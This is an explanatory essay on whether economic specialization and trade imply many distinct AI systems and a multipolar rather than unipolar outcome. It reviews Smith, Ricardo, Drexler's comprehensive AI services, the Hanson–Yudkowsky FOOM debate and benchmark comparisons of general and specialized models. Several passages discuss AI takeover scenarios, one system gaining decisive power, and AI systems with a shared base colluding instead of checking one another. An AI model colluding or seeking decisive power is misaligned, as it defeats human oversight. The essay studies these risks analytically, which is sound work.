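# Specialization, comparative advantage and trade as reasons to expect many distinct AI systems

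## What is the argument from specialization to many AI systems?

Specialization means that a person or firm concentrates on a narrow set of tasks. Since the eighteenth century, economists have credited it with much of the wealth of modern societies. A doctor who only operates becomes a better surgeon than one who operates occasionally, and can buy bread from someone who only bakes. Some forecasters apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). They expect advanced AI to arrive as many specialized systems that trade services with one another, while others expect a single system that can do nearly everything.

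The disagreement bears on who ends up with power. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) gave the hopeful version, that powerful AI is safer as many narrow systems, often supplied by separate firms, because no single system's task is broad enough to involve taking over the world. An outcome is called multipolar if no single AI system or project holds decisive power, and unipolar if one does. Since about 2020, general-purpose models have taken over much of the work that separate narrow systems were forecast to do, which is a good reason to check what the economics supports.

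AI products today usually start from a foundation model, which a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts, or lets others adapt, to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hid how unfinished such a model is, but in practice the two terms now mean the same thing. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on narrower data or tasks, such as radiology reports. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model, which recurs with every request. A definition on the forum LessWrong describes an AI service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task with bounded time and resources, which would include translating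 a contract but not running a company indefinitely.

### Pins, cloth and wine

Adam Smith (1776), in *Of the Division of Labor*, described a small workshop where ten men made pins. They divided the work into about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, straightening it, cutting it and pointing it. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith estimated that if they had worked separately and without training in the trade, each would have made fewer than twenty a day, and perhaps none.

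Smith gave three reasons why dividing labor raises output. A worker who repeats one operation becomes more skilled at it, loses no time switching between kinds of work, and is more likely to think of a machine that shortens the operation because his whole attention is on it. Smith supported the first reason with figures from nail-making. A blacksmith new to nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, a blacksmith who made them as a sideline could make eight hundred to a thousand, and boys who had never done any other work could make more than 2,300.

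Smith also saw that demand limits specialization. A full-time nailer would make 300,000 nails a year, but in the remote Highlands of Scotland he could not sell even one day's output in a year. Highland blacksmiths therefore did every kind of ironwork. The same limit applies to AI, because someone has to pay for training before the first sale, and a specialized model needs enough customers in its specialty to earn that money back. Broad models face a similar limit. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which examined what happens when many decision-makers share models, pointed out that foundation models are so expensive that they recover their cost only if people use them repeatedly.

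Smith's workers gain because each becomes better at something. David Ricardo (1817), in *On Foreign Trade*, showed that both sides can gain from trade even when nobody improves and one side is worse at everything. He supposed that a certain quantity of cloth took 100 men a year's work to make in England, and a certain quantity of wine 120. In Portugal, which is better at both, the same wine took 80 men and the same cloth 90. If Portugal trades its wine for England's cloth, Portugal gets the cloth with the labor of 80 men instead of 90, and England gets the wine with the labor of 100 instead of 120.

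The reason is opportunity cost, which is how much of one output a producer must give up to make a unit of another. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when its opportunity cost for that task is lower than another producer's, regardless of its absolute skill. In Ricardo's example, two men can both make shoes and hats. One is 20 percent better than the other at making hats and 33 percent better at making shoes, so both benefit if he makes only shoes and the other man makes only hats.

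### A worked example

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each have one hour. A can do either 6 code reviews (checks of a programmer's changes for errors) or 6 translations. B can do either 1 review or 3 translations.

| System | Reviews per hour | Translations per hour | Cost of one review | Cost of one translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1 translation | 1 review |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 translations | ⅓ review |

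If each system splits its hour evenly, A produces 3 reviews and 3 translations, and B produces half a review and 1.5 translations, for a total of 3.5 reviews and 4.5 translations. Suppose instead that B translates for the whole hour, producing 3 translations, while A spends three quarters of its hour on reviews, producing 4.5, and the last quarter on translations, producing 1.5. The total is then 4.5 reviews and 4.5 translations. The two systems produce one more review and just as many translations in the same hour, though neither has improved at either task.

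The last two columns of the table show where the extra review comes from. When B stops reviewing, the pair loses half a review and gains 1.5 translations. A can then do 1.5 fewer translations and, because a translation takes A as long as a review, 1.5 more reviews. Any exchange rate between a third of a review and one review per translation leaves both sides better off. At two thirds of a review per translation, B trades 1.5 translations for 1 review. A ends the hour with 3.5 reviews and 3 translations, and B with 1 review and 1.5 translations. Each has half a review more than it would have working alone.

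The example depends on two conditions. First, the systems must differ in how many translations they give up to do one review. If B could do 3 reviews or 3 translations, both systems would give up one translation per review, and reassigning the work would produce nothing extra. Second, nobody can put B's hour to a different use. If whoever pays for that hour can run a second copy of A in it, the two copies produce 6 reviews and 6 translations, and there is no work left for B.

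Ricardo made the equivalent point about countries, writing that if capital and labor moved freely, English capitalists would do best to have both wine and cloth made in Portugal, where making the cloth takes 90 men instead of the 100 needed in England. He thought this seldom happened because people distrust foreign governments and dislike leaving home. Copying a trained model to another computer is much easier than moving an industry to another country.

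### Differences that practice produces

Ricardo took the differences between producers as given. Countries differ in situation, climate and other "natural or artificial advantages", and trade makes use of those differences. Smith thought that differences in talent between people mostly resulted from their occupations. He wrote that a philosopher and a street porter were probably much alike until the age of six or eight, when they took up different occupations and their talents began to diverge. Buchanan and Yoon, in *A Smithean Perspective on Increasing Returns*, point out that on Smith's account exchange benefits both sides even among people who start out equal, while on Ricardo's the parties have to differ beforehand. Later economists have built formal models in which specialization doesn't depend on prior differences. For example, Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination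 Costs, and Knowledge*, assumed that workers have identical natural gifts.

The case for many AI systems rests mostly on Smith's idea that specialization creates differences in ability. A neural network has no talent for law or chemistry before training. Two copies of one foundation model start out identical, more alike than any two children, but if a developer fine-tunes one on contracts and the other on radiology reports, they come to have different opportunity costs. Some differences between AI systems are more like the differences in climate in Ricardo's account. One system may have access to a hospital's records or a laboratory robot that another lacks, and training cannot supply that access. But a developer can usually grant or withdraw it, so even these differences are less fixed than climate.

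### The argument in five steps

A recent version comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform any task that humans routinely perform, might first appear. Their hypothesis is a "patchwork AGI": general capability in a network of narrower agents, with no single agent possessing all of it. They are mainly interested in the dangers of such a network and do not promise that it would keep power dispersed. Put together with the older hope for a world without a dominant AI, the reasoning goes like this:

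1. For many tasks, a specialized system does better work than a general one, or equally good work for less money.
2. Developers therefore build specialized systems.
3. No specialist can do everything that its users want, so specialists have to trade with one another.
4. AI capability therefore sits in many distinct systems, and none of them has all of it.
5. No one system dominates, and the outcome is multipolar.

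Step 1 claims that specialized models do better work than general ones and that they cost less, and either claim would be enough for the argument. Tomašev and colleagues rely mainly on cost. They argue that the most capable models are too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often settle for cheaper ones that are "good enough", and that even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialized model might still cost slightly less. These claims can be tested by checking whether specialized models still outperform general ones on any tasks, and whether smaller models cost less to run for the same result. Humans specialize partly because learning takes years and nobody can copy a colleague's skill. If AI developers can copy skills freely, step 1 needs some other support, perhaps from limits on how much any one model can hold.

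The move to step 2 is less safe than it looks, because a specialist has to be better or cheaper by enough to repay the cost of building and updating it. Drexler (2019) observed in *Reframing Superintelligence*, the main statement of the services view, that no single AI service needs every AI competence. That is true, but it leaves open whether it is cheaper to train only the competences a service needs or to use a model that already has them and many others. The outcomes of forecasts made before 2020 are evidence on this question, and so are the reasons general-purpose models displaced separately trained ones. The general-purpose computer is an older parallel, since it replaced equipment designed for particular jobs.

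Tomašev and colleagues illustrate step 3 with a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for company filings and market news, a third to extract the revenue and income figures, and a fourth to analyze the trend by running code. The coordinating agent then writes the summary. Agents can only divide work like this if they can find and talk to each other. Smith made the same point with dogs. The mastiff is strong and the greyhound is fast, but neither benefits from the other's ability because dogs cannot barter. Shared communication standards are an attempt to make this kind of exchange possible for AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to stay sparse if the cost of connecting them remains high.

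The weak part of this step is its claim about trade. In the financial example, all four agents could belong to one company, or be four roles that a single model plays in turn. Hanson connects this to what economists call the make-or-buy decision. A firm tends to do a job itself when the job needs tight coordination with its other choices or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise it tends to buy. He describes the dispute over AI services as a disagreement about the size of the natural "lumps", sets of tasks that would be wasteful to split among several services. One of the critics he quotes thinks the lumps will be big, because services that need similar faculties would run more efficiently as a single system. Step 3 can therefore be tested directly by checking whether AI systems already sell specialized services to each other, or whether the division of labor is moving inside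 single systems.

Step 4 depends on what counts as a distinct system, and especially on whether models derived from the same base model do. Step 5 can also be true without the other four, because several rival general-purpose models might hold each other in check.

### Four meanings of "distinct"

Two AI systems can differ in their weights, the base model they derive from, their owner, or their goals. A system's goals are the results it acts to bring about, whether they come from training or from instructions. Two systems often differ in some of these ways but not in others.

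| Pair of systems | Different weights? | Different base model? | Different owner? | Different goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legal and a medical model that one company fine-tunes from one base | Yes | No | No | Different tasks, perhaps nothing more |
| Unmodified copies of one downloadable model at two rival firms | No | No | Yes | Depends on each firm's instructions |
| Two models that one company trains separately from scratch | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on training and instructions |
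| The main models of two competing companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on training and instructions |

Specialization by fine-tuning produces the first kind of difference but doesn't guarantee any of the others. That is enough for a division of labor and, on a loose reading, for step 4, but not for step 5. A company might have a hundred fine-tuned specialists, each with its own weights, all under one management. If that company held decisive power, the outcome would be unipolar, because the definition covers projects as well as systems.

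A common base model causes problems even when the specialists have different owners. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted model inherits the flaws of its foundation, so an attack or error that works on one specialist may work on all of them. Common origins may also help systems act together. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage of AI collectives, because members that are copies of one base model have less conflict with each other. Less conflict helps a group write a financial report, but it is close to a disadvantage if the members are supposed to keep each other in check. Drexler, who wanted AI systems to check one another, listed similarity among actors, such as shared histories and objectives, as one of the conditions that make collusion easier, and diversity as one that disrupts it.

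Separate owners and separate goals are thus the senses that matter most for step 5, and specialization doesn't imply either. Even both together may not be enough for step 5, because agents can form groups that act as a unit, as people do in corporations. Tomašev and colleagues expect some AI agents to do this.

Step 5 also needs some reason to think that no system is strong enough to manage without the rest. In the worked example both systems gain from trade, but if trade stopped and each went back to splitting its hour, B would lose half of its reviews while A would lose only a seventh. A would still do six times as many reviews as B and twice as many translations.

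## What was forecast before 2020, and how have the forecasts fared?

Forecasts of many specialized AI systems go back at least to 1988, when the computer scientist Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described "agoric" computing, named after the agora, the marketplace of a Greek city. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson describes their vision as software made of many small modules, each providing a service and holding its own resources and property rights. A module that compresses images, for example, might pay for its processor time and charge other modules for its work. This was a design for software more than a prediction about AI, so it contains few predictions to check. But Hanson thinks Drexler built his 2019 forecast on it, and it already divides ability among many separate parts that trade with each other.

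### The debate of 2008

In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, began a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it far surpassed everything else, an event they called "FOOM". Yudkowsky thought this likely and expected it to take weeks or hours. Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, with no single system able to do all the work. The two debated again in person in 2011, and the collected text, which includes essays up to 2013, is about 700 pages long.

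Hanson argued from the history of other technologies that most tools become effective through thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He thought powerful insights into the overall design of a mind were rare. Yudkowsky thought about ten deep insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. He also argued that an AI could not replace a human in one demanding job, such as biology research, unless it could learn many other jobs too. He compared an AI that could do only the one job to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He made an exception for programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat humans in a specialized and inhuman way.

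In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong reviewer judged the debate fifteen years later by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by events since then.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who came closer, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer emulations of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, on weak evidence |
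| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help other projects? | Seldom | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without most accumulated human knowledge? | Yes | No | Hard to call |
| Will simple designs generalize across many domains? | Yes, he said later | No, according to Yudkowsky | Hard to call |

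Overall, the reviewer thinks Hanson did a little better, though someone who weighted the Cyc prediction heavily could call it a tie. Nothing between 2023 and late 2026 has overturned any of the clear results.

The last row matters most for specialization, and Yudkowsky has said that he was right about it. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains, and that he had replied that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". He considered GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, simpler in design and more general than even he had argued for, and concluded that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin ...". The reviewer searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it in other words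 or elsewhere, and the reviewer grants that the text generally supports him. But without the passage, there is no prediction to credit to Yudkowsky or count against Hanson.

The text contains the claim about toasters, which the reviewer left unscored in 2023 because no AI could yet plan over long periods. By late 2026 the claim looks good. General-purpose models now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, and the same models can translate a contract or answer a medical question.

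Hanson held that an AI would need much of civilization's accumulated knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought the right design could skip a lot of it. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson called this very small evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge. General-purpose models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for the data, more than for the model's architecture. GPT-3 and its successors therefore support Hanson's view of what a system needs in order to generalize, though they also support Yudkowsky's view of how far one system can generalize.

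### What Drexler claimed in 2019

In his 2019 report, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. He proposed a model he called "comprehensive AI services", in which a growing collection of services can together do any task, including developing new services.

Each service does a bounded task for a client, who may be a person or another program. He expected services of different kinds to run on largely separate systems, though he wrote only that developers "will or readily could" separate them. Each system would use narrower services in turn. His examples were language translation, theorem proving, aircraft design, computer hacking, computer security and military strategy. A system with a narrow task could still have broad knowledge. He thought a translation system would benefit from knowing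 history, chemistry and engineering, and that optimizing it for translation would keep all of this knowledge directed at translation.

Drexler also separated learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. In humans the two usually go together, but an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a version that stays fixed. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new services, and no single product has to have it.

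Drexler explained how narrow services could add up to general ability by picturing tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor, and a broader service is a larger tile. A neural network can turn a request into a list of numbers that gives its position, and software can then look for services nearby. This kind of search was already practical at scale. One algorithm could find the 100 nearest neighbors among more than ten million items in milliseconds, and Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalog of billions. A request that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a system that trains a new service, which takes longer. That system is backed by a still broader and slower one that does AI research. Drexler argued that good enough matching reduces the need to make any one model broad.

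He thought broad systems would always work by coordinating narrower ones. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering separately and in parallel, because these bodies of knowledge depend little on each other, and he expected the same to hold for machines. Researchers were still struggling to make one system transfer what it learned between similar games, so he questioned whether training one system on radically different tasks would bring a compelling advantage. He found it "difficult to imagine what 'single-system generalization' could even mean" for the full range of human knowledge.

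Drexler concluded that an "AGI agent" offered no compelling value. By this he meant a single system that contains its own development process, modifies itself and tends to pursue goals in the world. He argued that services could do anything useful that such an agent could do, and that separate services could also compete with and check each other. He still thought AGI would probably come "unless actively prevented", because so many people wanted to build it. He considered automated AI research compatible with strong or weak centralization, and thought accelerating progress could concentrate capabilities. His report therefore supports the steps from specialization to many systems, but not the last step, from many systems to a multipolar outcome.

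### Objections, and Hanson's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report on LessWrong in January 2019, drew the opposite lesson from deep learning. In end-to-end training, one network learns the whole path from input to result, without hand-designed stages. Shah pointed out that this had beaten more structured approaches in computer vision and language and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He agreed that services would come first, since structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing power, but he expected a single integrated agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. In the discussion under his summary, he gave a more testable version of the forecast, in which modular systems come first for any particular task and integrated ones gradually replace them as computing power, data and model capacity grow. Drexler answered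 by email that integrated agents seem more efficient only because their mechanism is hidden in an opaque box. That is a fair point about complexity, but it doesn't address Shah's evidence about performance.

Peter McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, was undecided. Modularity normally makes software easier to develop, but he thought it mattered less in machine learning, where a system often relearns things it could delegate to another component. But developers were still giving each system a narrow job and using human judgment to combine the results. He proposed self-driving cars as a test: the driving software would contain more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was right about modularity, and fewer if he was wrong. Almost no other claim in the dispute is as specific, but the test still needs a rule for deciding when two modules count as independently trained.

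In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubted that complex work can be divided neatly among separate AI services. Writing his comments required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations, essays and background knowledge and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He objected only to modules whose roles humans specify, or can even understand, because he expected networks that work out their own internal organization to outcompete them.

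Ngo was also the critic who expected large lumps because many services need similar faculties. (Hanson quotes the passage directly after one by Shah, which makes it look like Shah's.) Humans reuse most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. Ngo thought a single system that did the same, and learned new tasks as fast as people do, would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. A commenter on Shah's summary, jvmncs, suggested a middle option in which a text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator could all use one language-modeling service and improve it by sending back their errors. Shah broadly agreed. Of the possibilities raised in that exchange, this one most resembles today's foundation models.

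Hanson responded to all three critics in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. He had earlier argued that innovation rarely comes in large lumps, and he now took a similar view of tasks. He compared his opponents with Marx and Engels, who expected one monopolist to dominate each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. Most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow that large, because the make-or-buy decision usually favors smaller ones. Machine learning had removed some of the visible structure from software, but Hanson thought it a vast exaggeration to conclude that much broader systems would have little internal structure. He wrote that beginners make the same mistake when they overestimate how easy it is to build a large program without structure.

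This analogy is incomplete because the make-or-buy literature explains the boundaries between firms, which are boundaries of ownership. A thousand independent firms can sell a thousand different services that all run on one company's model. Evidence about the size of firms therefore does not settle Ngo's argument, which was about whether a single system can produce many abilities more cheaply than separate systems can.

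### One system per task

A month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a forerunner of today's general-purpose models. In 2023, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, but that a single general technology now provided translation, summaries, conversation, medical answers and computer code. As of 2026, general-purpose models do at least three of the six jobs he had listed as candidates for separate systems (translating, proving theorems and breaking into computer networks). His original sentence has not been refuted, because it said only "readily could" and a company could still build a separate system for each job. But it was wrong as a forecast of what developers would do. He was also wrong to doubt that generalization by a single system even made sense.

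Drexler defended his forecast in 2023 by arguing that generality makes specialization easier. Developers can fit a general model to a role by fine-tuning it or by giving it context in a prompt, and the result can be cheaper, better or more reliable. That is true, but it changes what the forecast is about. A model prompted to act as a tax adviser has the same weights, base model and owner as before, and it can still write poetry if someone changes the prompt. Such roles are services in Drexler's sense, but the argument for many AI systems depends on those systems having different abilities.

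### Modular structure

Shah's forecast has done better than Drexler's at the level of the individual trained model. One network now does work that used to require several separately trained components linked together. If anything, Shah was too cautious. He was writing about integration within a task and thought it reasonable to expect that integrated systems would still specialize in particular bounded tasks, but developers have since combined many tasks in one network. Drexler granted in 2023 that this significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a single general system would be more complex than a set of services.

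Developers surround a model with a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory, roles and sub-agents, and some products use several models. Drexler saw the spread of such toolchains as support for his view that broad systems coordinate narrower ones, and it does partly support that view. But in 2019 he expected the narrow systems to hold the specialized knowledge and the coordinator to do the matching and managing. In many 2026 products, the coordinator is a general-purpose model that holds far more knowledge than the search engine or calculator it uses.

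In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson predicted that systems of much larger scope will need "a lot more" structure. This cannot be scored because he did not say how to measure structure. Both a single network with a large scaffold and a hundred linked specialists would fit the prediction.

### Many instances

Drexler expected AI to run as very large numbers of copies that share what they learn, and this forecast has held up well. In Drexler's example, N self-driving cars that pool their experience gather a given amount of it in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car is 1/N of the total. Developers of general-purpose models likewise spread their training costs over many running copies.

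The same arithmetic is also a reason to expect fewer distinct systems. Suppose that training a model costs $100 million and a million customers share the cost, so each customer's share is $100. If ten companies each spend $100 million on a specialized model and divide the customers equally, each customer's share rises to $1,000. The specialized models then have to be enough better, or enough less expensive to run, to make up the difference. Copies of one model can also provide many services to many clients with the same weights and base model.

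### Agents

Drexler was right that developers could produce broad abilities without first building an agent. GPT-3 acquired its abilities by learning to predict text, without acting in the world. He was also right that people would build agents anyway. His claim that agents have no compelling value is harder to judge.

McCluskey looked for a case in which the delay caused by human oversight would give people a strong incentive to use an AI agent. He considered curing cancer. Drexler wanted humans, with AI assistance, to break that goal into narrower ones and check that each was acceptable, rather than leave an AI to pursue it alone. McCluskey guessed that this might delay a cure by hours or by months. He could think of no realistic example that gave people a strong enough incentive, but he found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling. Demand for agents has since come from more ordinary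 work. By 2026, people were giving general-purpose models jobs such as rewriting a large program and letting them plan and carry out the steps for hours or days, because checking every step would use up much of the time saved.

In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them, and give the combination access to the internet. Many agents in 2026 work roughly like this, often with one model in both roles. Shah replied that Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, because its aims depend on its user's request. By that standard, a coding agent that spends a day on an assigned job with fixed weights is a service, and Drexler's claim holds. If "agent" means a general system that plans and acts by itself, the claim has failed, because companies now compete to sell such systems.

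The definitions are too loose to show which of these readings is right. In 2019 Ngo complained that Drexler was replacing the usual fuzzy concept of AGI with an equally fuzzy concept of a service, and Drexler agreed that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. Drexler also wrote that "comprehensive" in his model's name meant in effect the same as "general" in AGI, so almost any new ability can count as one more service. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models had made general agents more directly accessible than he had thought.

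### Gradual arrival

Hanson and Drexler both expected AI to advance through many contributions, without one system leaping ahead of the rest. Drexler thought that automating AI research could still bring about an intelligence explosion, but one spread across many tools and teams. The forecast has held up to late 2026. Rival companies have improved AI's abilities through a long series of releases, staying within months of each other, and AI has taken over more and more of the work of AI research without any one system rewriting itself in isolation.

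This does not refute Yudkowsky, who said only that the jump would come "at some point in the development of Artificial Intelligence". His related expectations have fared worse. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts, he estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, and expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware. Progress has instead depended on enormous increases in computing power, which few organizations can afford.

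Drexler, Shah and Ngo disagreed about much in 2019, but all three expected a wide range of AI services to come before any powerful general agent. Ngo thought services might replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before such an agent arrived. For example, an AI might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as they do. This could technically still come true, because Ngo was comparing services with a single system that equals or beats every human at nearly all cognitive tasks. But models that can attempt almost any written task arrived while people still held most of those jobs, and many of the jobs had no specialized system yet. A company that trains a legal model in 2026 has to compete with general-purpose models that its customers already use.

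## Why did general-purpose models replace separately trained ones?

General-purpose models took over most language work because one expensive training run can serve many tasks, so each further task costs little to add, and because training on many tasks makes a model better at each of them. The cost advantage would hold even if broad training did not improve quality.

### One training run, many tasks

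If training a model from scratch for one task costs S, automating N tasks this way costs N × S. Training a general-purpose model once for G and adapting it to each task for A costs G + N × A. When A is less than S, the general model costs less in total if N is greater than G / (S − A).

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, illustrated this with invented figures while looking back at Drexler's forecast. He set S at $1 trillion, G at $999 billion and A at $1 billion.

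| Number of tasks | Separate models | One general model, adapted | Cost per task with the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion | $500.5 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | about $11 billion |

For one task the two approaches cost the same. For 100 tasks, separate training costs about 91 times as much.

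These figures are biased toward the general model because they assume that it costs no more than a narrow model even if it does only one task. In practice, a general model probably has to be larger than a narrow one to do the same task equally well. But the conclusion holds even if G is much higher. If the general model cost $50 trillion, with S and A unchanged, it would pay for itself from the 51st task onward, and an economy contains far more tasks than that.

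*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a similar cost structure in the actual market for foundation models. A developer pays a large fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for each area of application, and a low cost each time someone uses the model. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Exact figures for fine-tuning are hard to get, but fine-tuning takes much less time, data and computing power than the initial training. The customer often has the data already, as when a healthcare provider adapts a model with its own treatment records. Barnett's calculation leaves out the cost of each use, which he thought was the main remaining reason to specialize.

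Economies of scale lower a product's average cost as a producer makes more of it, while economies of scope let one producer make several products for less than separate producers would spend. Barnett's calculation is about economies of scope, which Korinek and Vipra expect to be very large for foundation models because the same model can edit text, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice. Some tasks could never earn back the cost of training a dedicated model. Almost nobody would pay to train one to decipher old coded letters, for example, so if an AI system does that job, it will probably be a general one.

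If the fixed cost is this important, few companies will train base models. Barnett argued that a company whose models were a hundredth the scale of the leader's would have almost no customers. According to Korinek and Vipra, spending on computing power for the leading models had been growing about threefold a year, so a company that kept its budget constant would fall a hundredfold behind in roughly four years. High fixed costs have so far kept most firms out, but they have not produced a monopoly, and the market Korinek and Vipra observed was becoming more crowded. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 AI labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and xAI, founded in March 2023, had reached the top three within 17 months.

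Barnett's figures also imply that automation arrives more suddenly with a general model. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on automation, the first task is automated after one year with either approach. Separate models then automate one more task each year, reaching the hundredth after a century, while a general model automates the other 99 in about five weeks. Barnett called this one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

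He also pointed out that generality comes in degrees, since GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He guessed that a model that can automate almost everything would take five to ten orders of magnitude more training computation than one that can automate a few valuable tasks. Since then, there has been no single jump, but each new model has tended to improve at many tasks at once, which puts events between his picture and Hanson's.

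### Why broad training helps with narrow tasks

Transfer, or improvement on one task from training on others, happens because tasks have parts in common. Reading a contract takes grammar, arithmetic, an understanding of dates and some idea of why people break promises. A model that also trains on news, textbooks and novels sees far more examples of each than one trained only on contracts, so it needs contracts only to learn what is peculiar to them. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method is best at every conceivable task, but the tasks people pay for overlap a good deal, and models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others.

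*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares general-purpose models with specialized ones, including on 1,147 questions about company finances that require calculations such as working out profit growth from a table. FinQANet, a model fine-tuned for these questions, got 68.9 percent right. GPT-4 got 68.8 percent with no fine-tuning for the task and no worked examples, and 78 percent when prompted to reason step by step. Human experts got 91 percent.

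GPT-4's score must come from training on other material, unless that training included these questions or very similar ones. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders cannot rule this out. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the unrelated material. Developers often credit transfer. Anthropic wrote that any cybersecurity skill its model Claude Sonnet 5 shows "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training", though the company inferred this rather than measuring it.

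Specialized models also benefit from general training. FinBERT, which judges the tone of financial news, started as a general language model, and its developers then trained it further on financial text. For language tasks, developers usually choose how much specialized training to add to a general model.

People often explain the success of general models with Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", but the essay is about general methods. It argues that over 70 years of AI research, methods that could exploit growing computing power, mainly search and learning, repeatedly beat methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. Its examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A general method can still produce a very narrow system, such as AlphaGo Zero, which fits the lesson well but can only play Go. Explaining why general models succeeded therefore requires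 a further premise, such as transfer between tasks or shared costs.

### Finance

BloombergGPT was an early attempt to compete with general models by training a separate one. Bloomberg, a financial data company, trained it on a mix of financial and general text. It has 50 billion parameters, or weights. Li and colleagues compared its published scores with their own results for GPT-4. The table also includes BLOOM, an older general model with 176 billion parameters, and the best small model that researchers had trained for each task. All scores are out of 100.

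| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | BLOOM | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 50 | 84 |
| Tone of financial posts and news, by topic | 88 | 75 | 53 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86 | 82 | 77 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 56 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about finances | 76 | 43 | 36 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, mostly by wide margins, although OpenAI had not built it for finance. Small models did better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did. They clearly beat it on headlines and on finding names. On a further task, identifying how two entities in a company filing are related, one small model scored 56 and GPT-4 scored 47.

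A conditional random field, a statistical technique older than modern language models, was best at finding names. It scored 83 after training on similar agreements but only 17 after training on a different kind of text, while GPT-4 scored 36 without any examples. A company with a fixed task and plenty of labeled examples could therefore still do better with a small model in 2023. BloombergGPT, which was expensive to train and covered a whole industry, did worse on most tasks than a model whose developer could spread its cost over every industry.

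### Medicine

The medical tests are more recent, and their results conflict. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems' treatment plans for 20 invented patients. Two were medical products, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which retrieve medical documents and use them in their answers, and the third was ChatGPT-5 Thinking. Seven specialists from different German university hospitals rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. On six criteria, including safety and adherence to guidelines, ChatGPT's average scores were between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5, and the medical products' were between 2.3 and 2.9. The specialists placed ChatGPT first in 135 of their 140 rankings.

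Some of this gap may come from differences in response time and length. ChatGPT took an average of 159 seconds per answer, compared with 9 for OpenEvidence, and ChatGPT's answers were almost three times as long. The researchers also removed citations, one of OpenEvidence's selling points, to keep the test blind.

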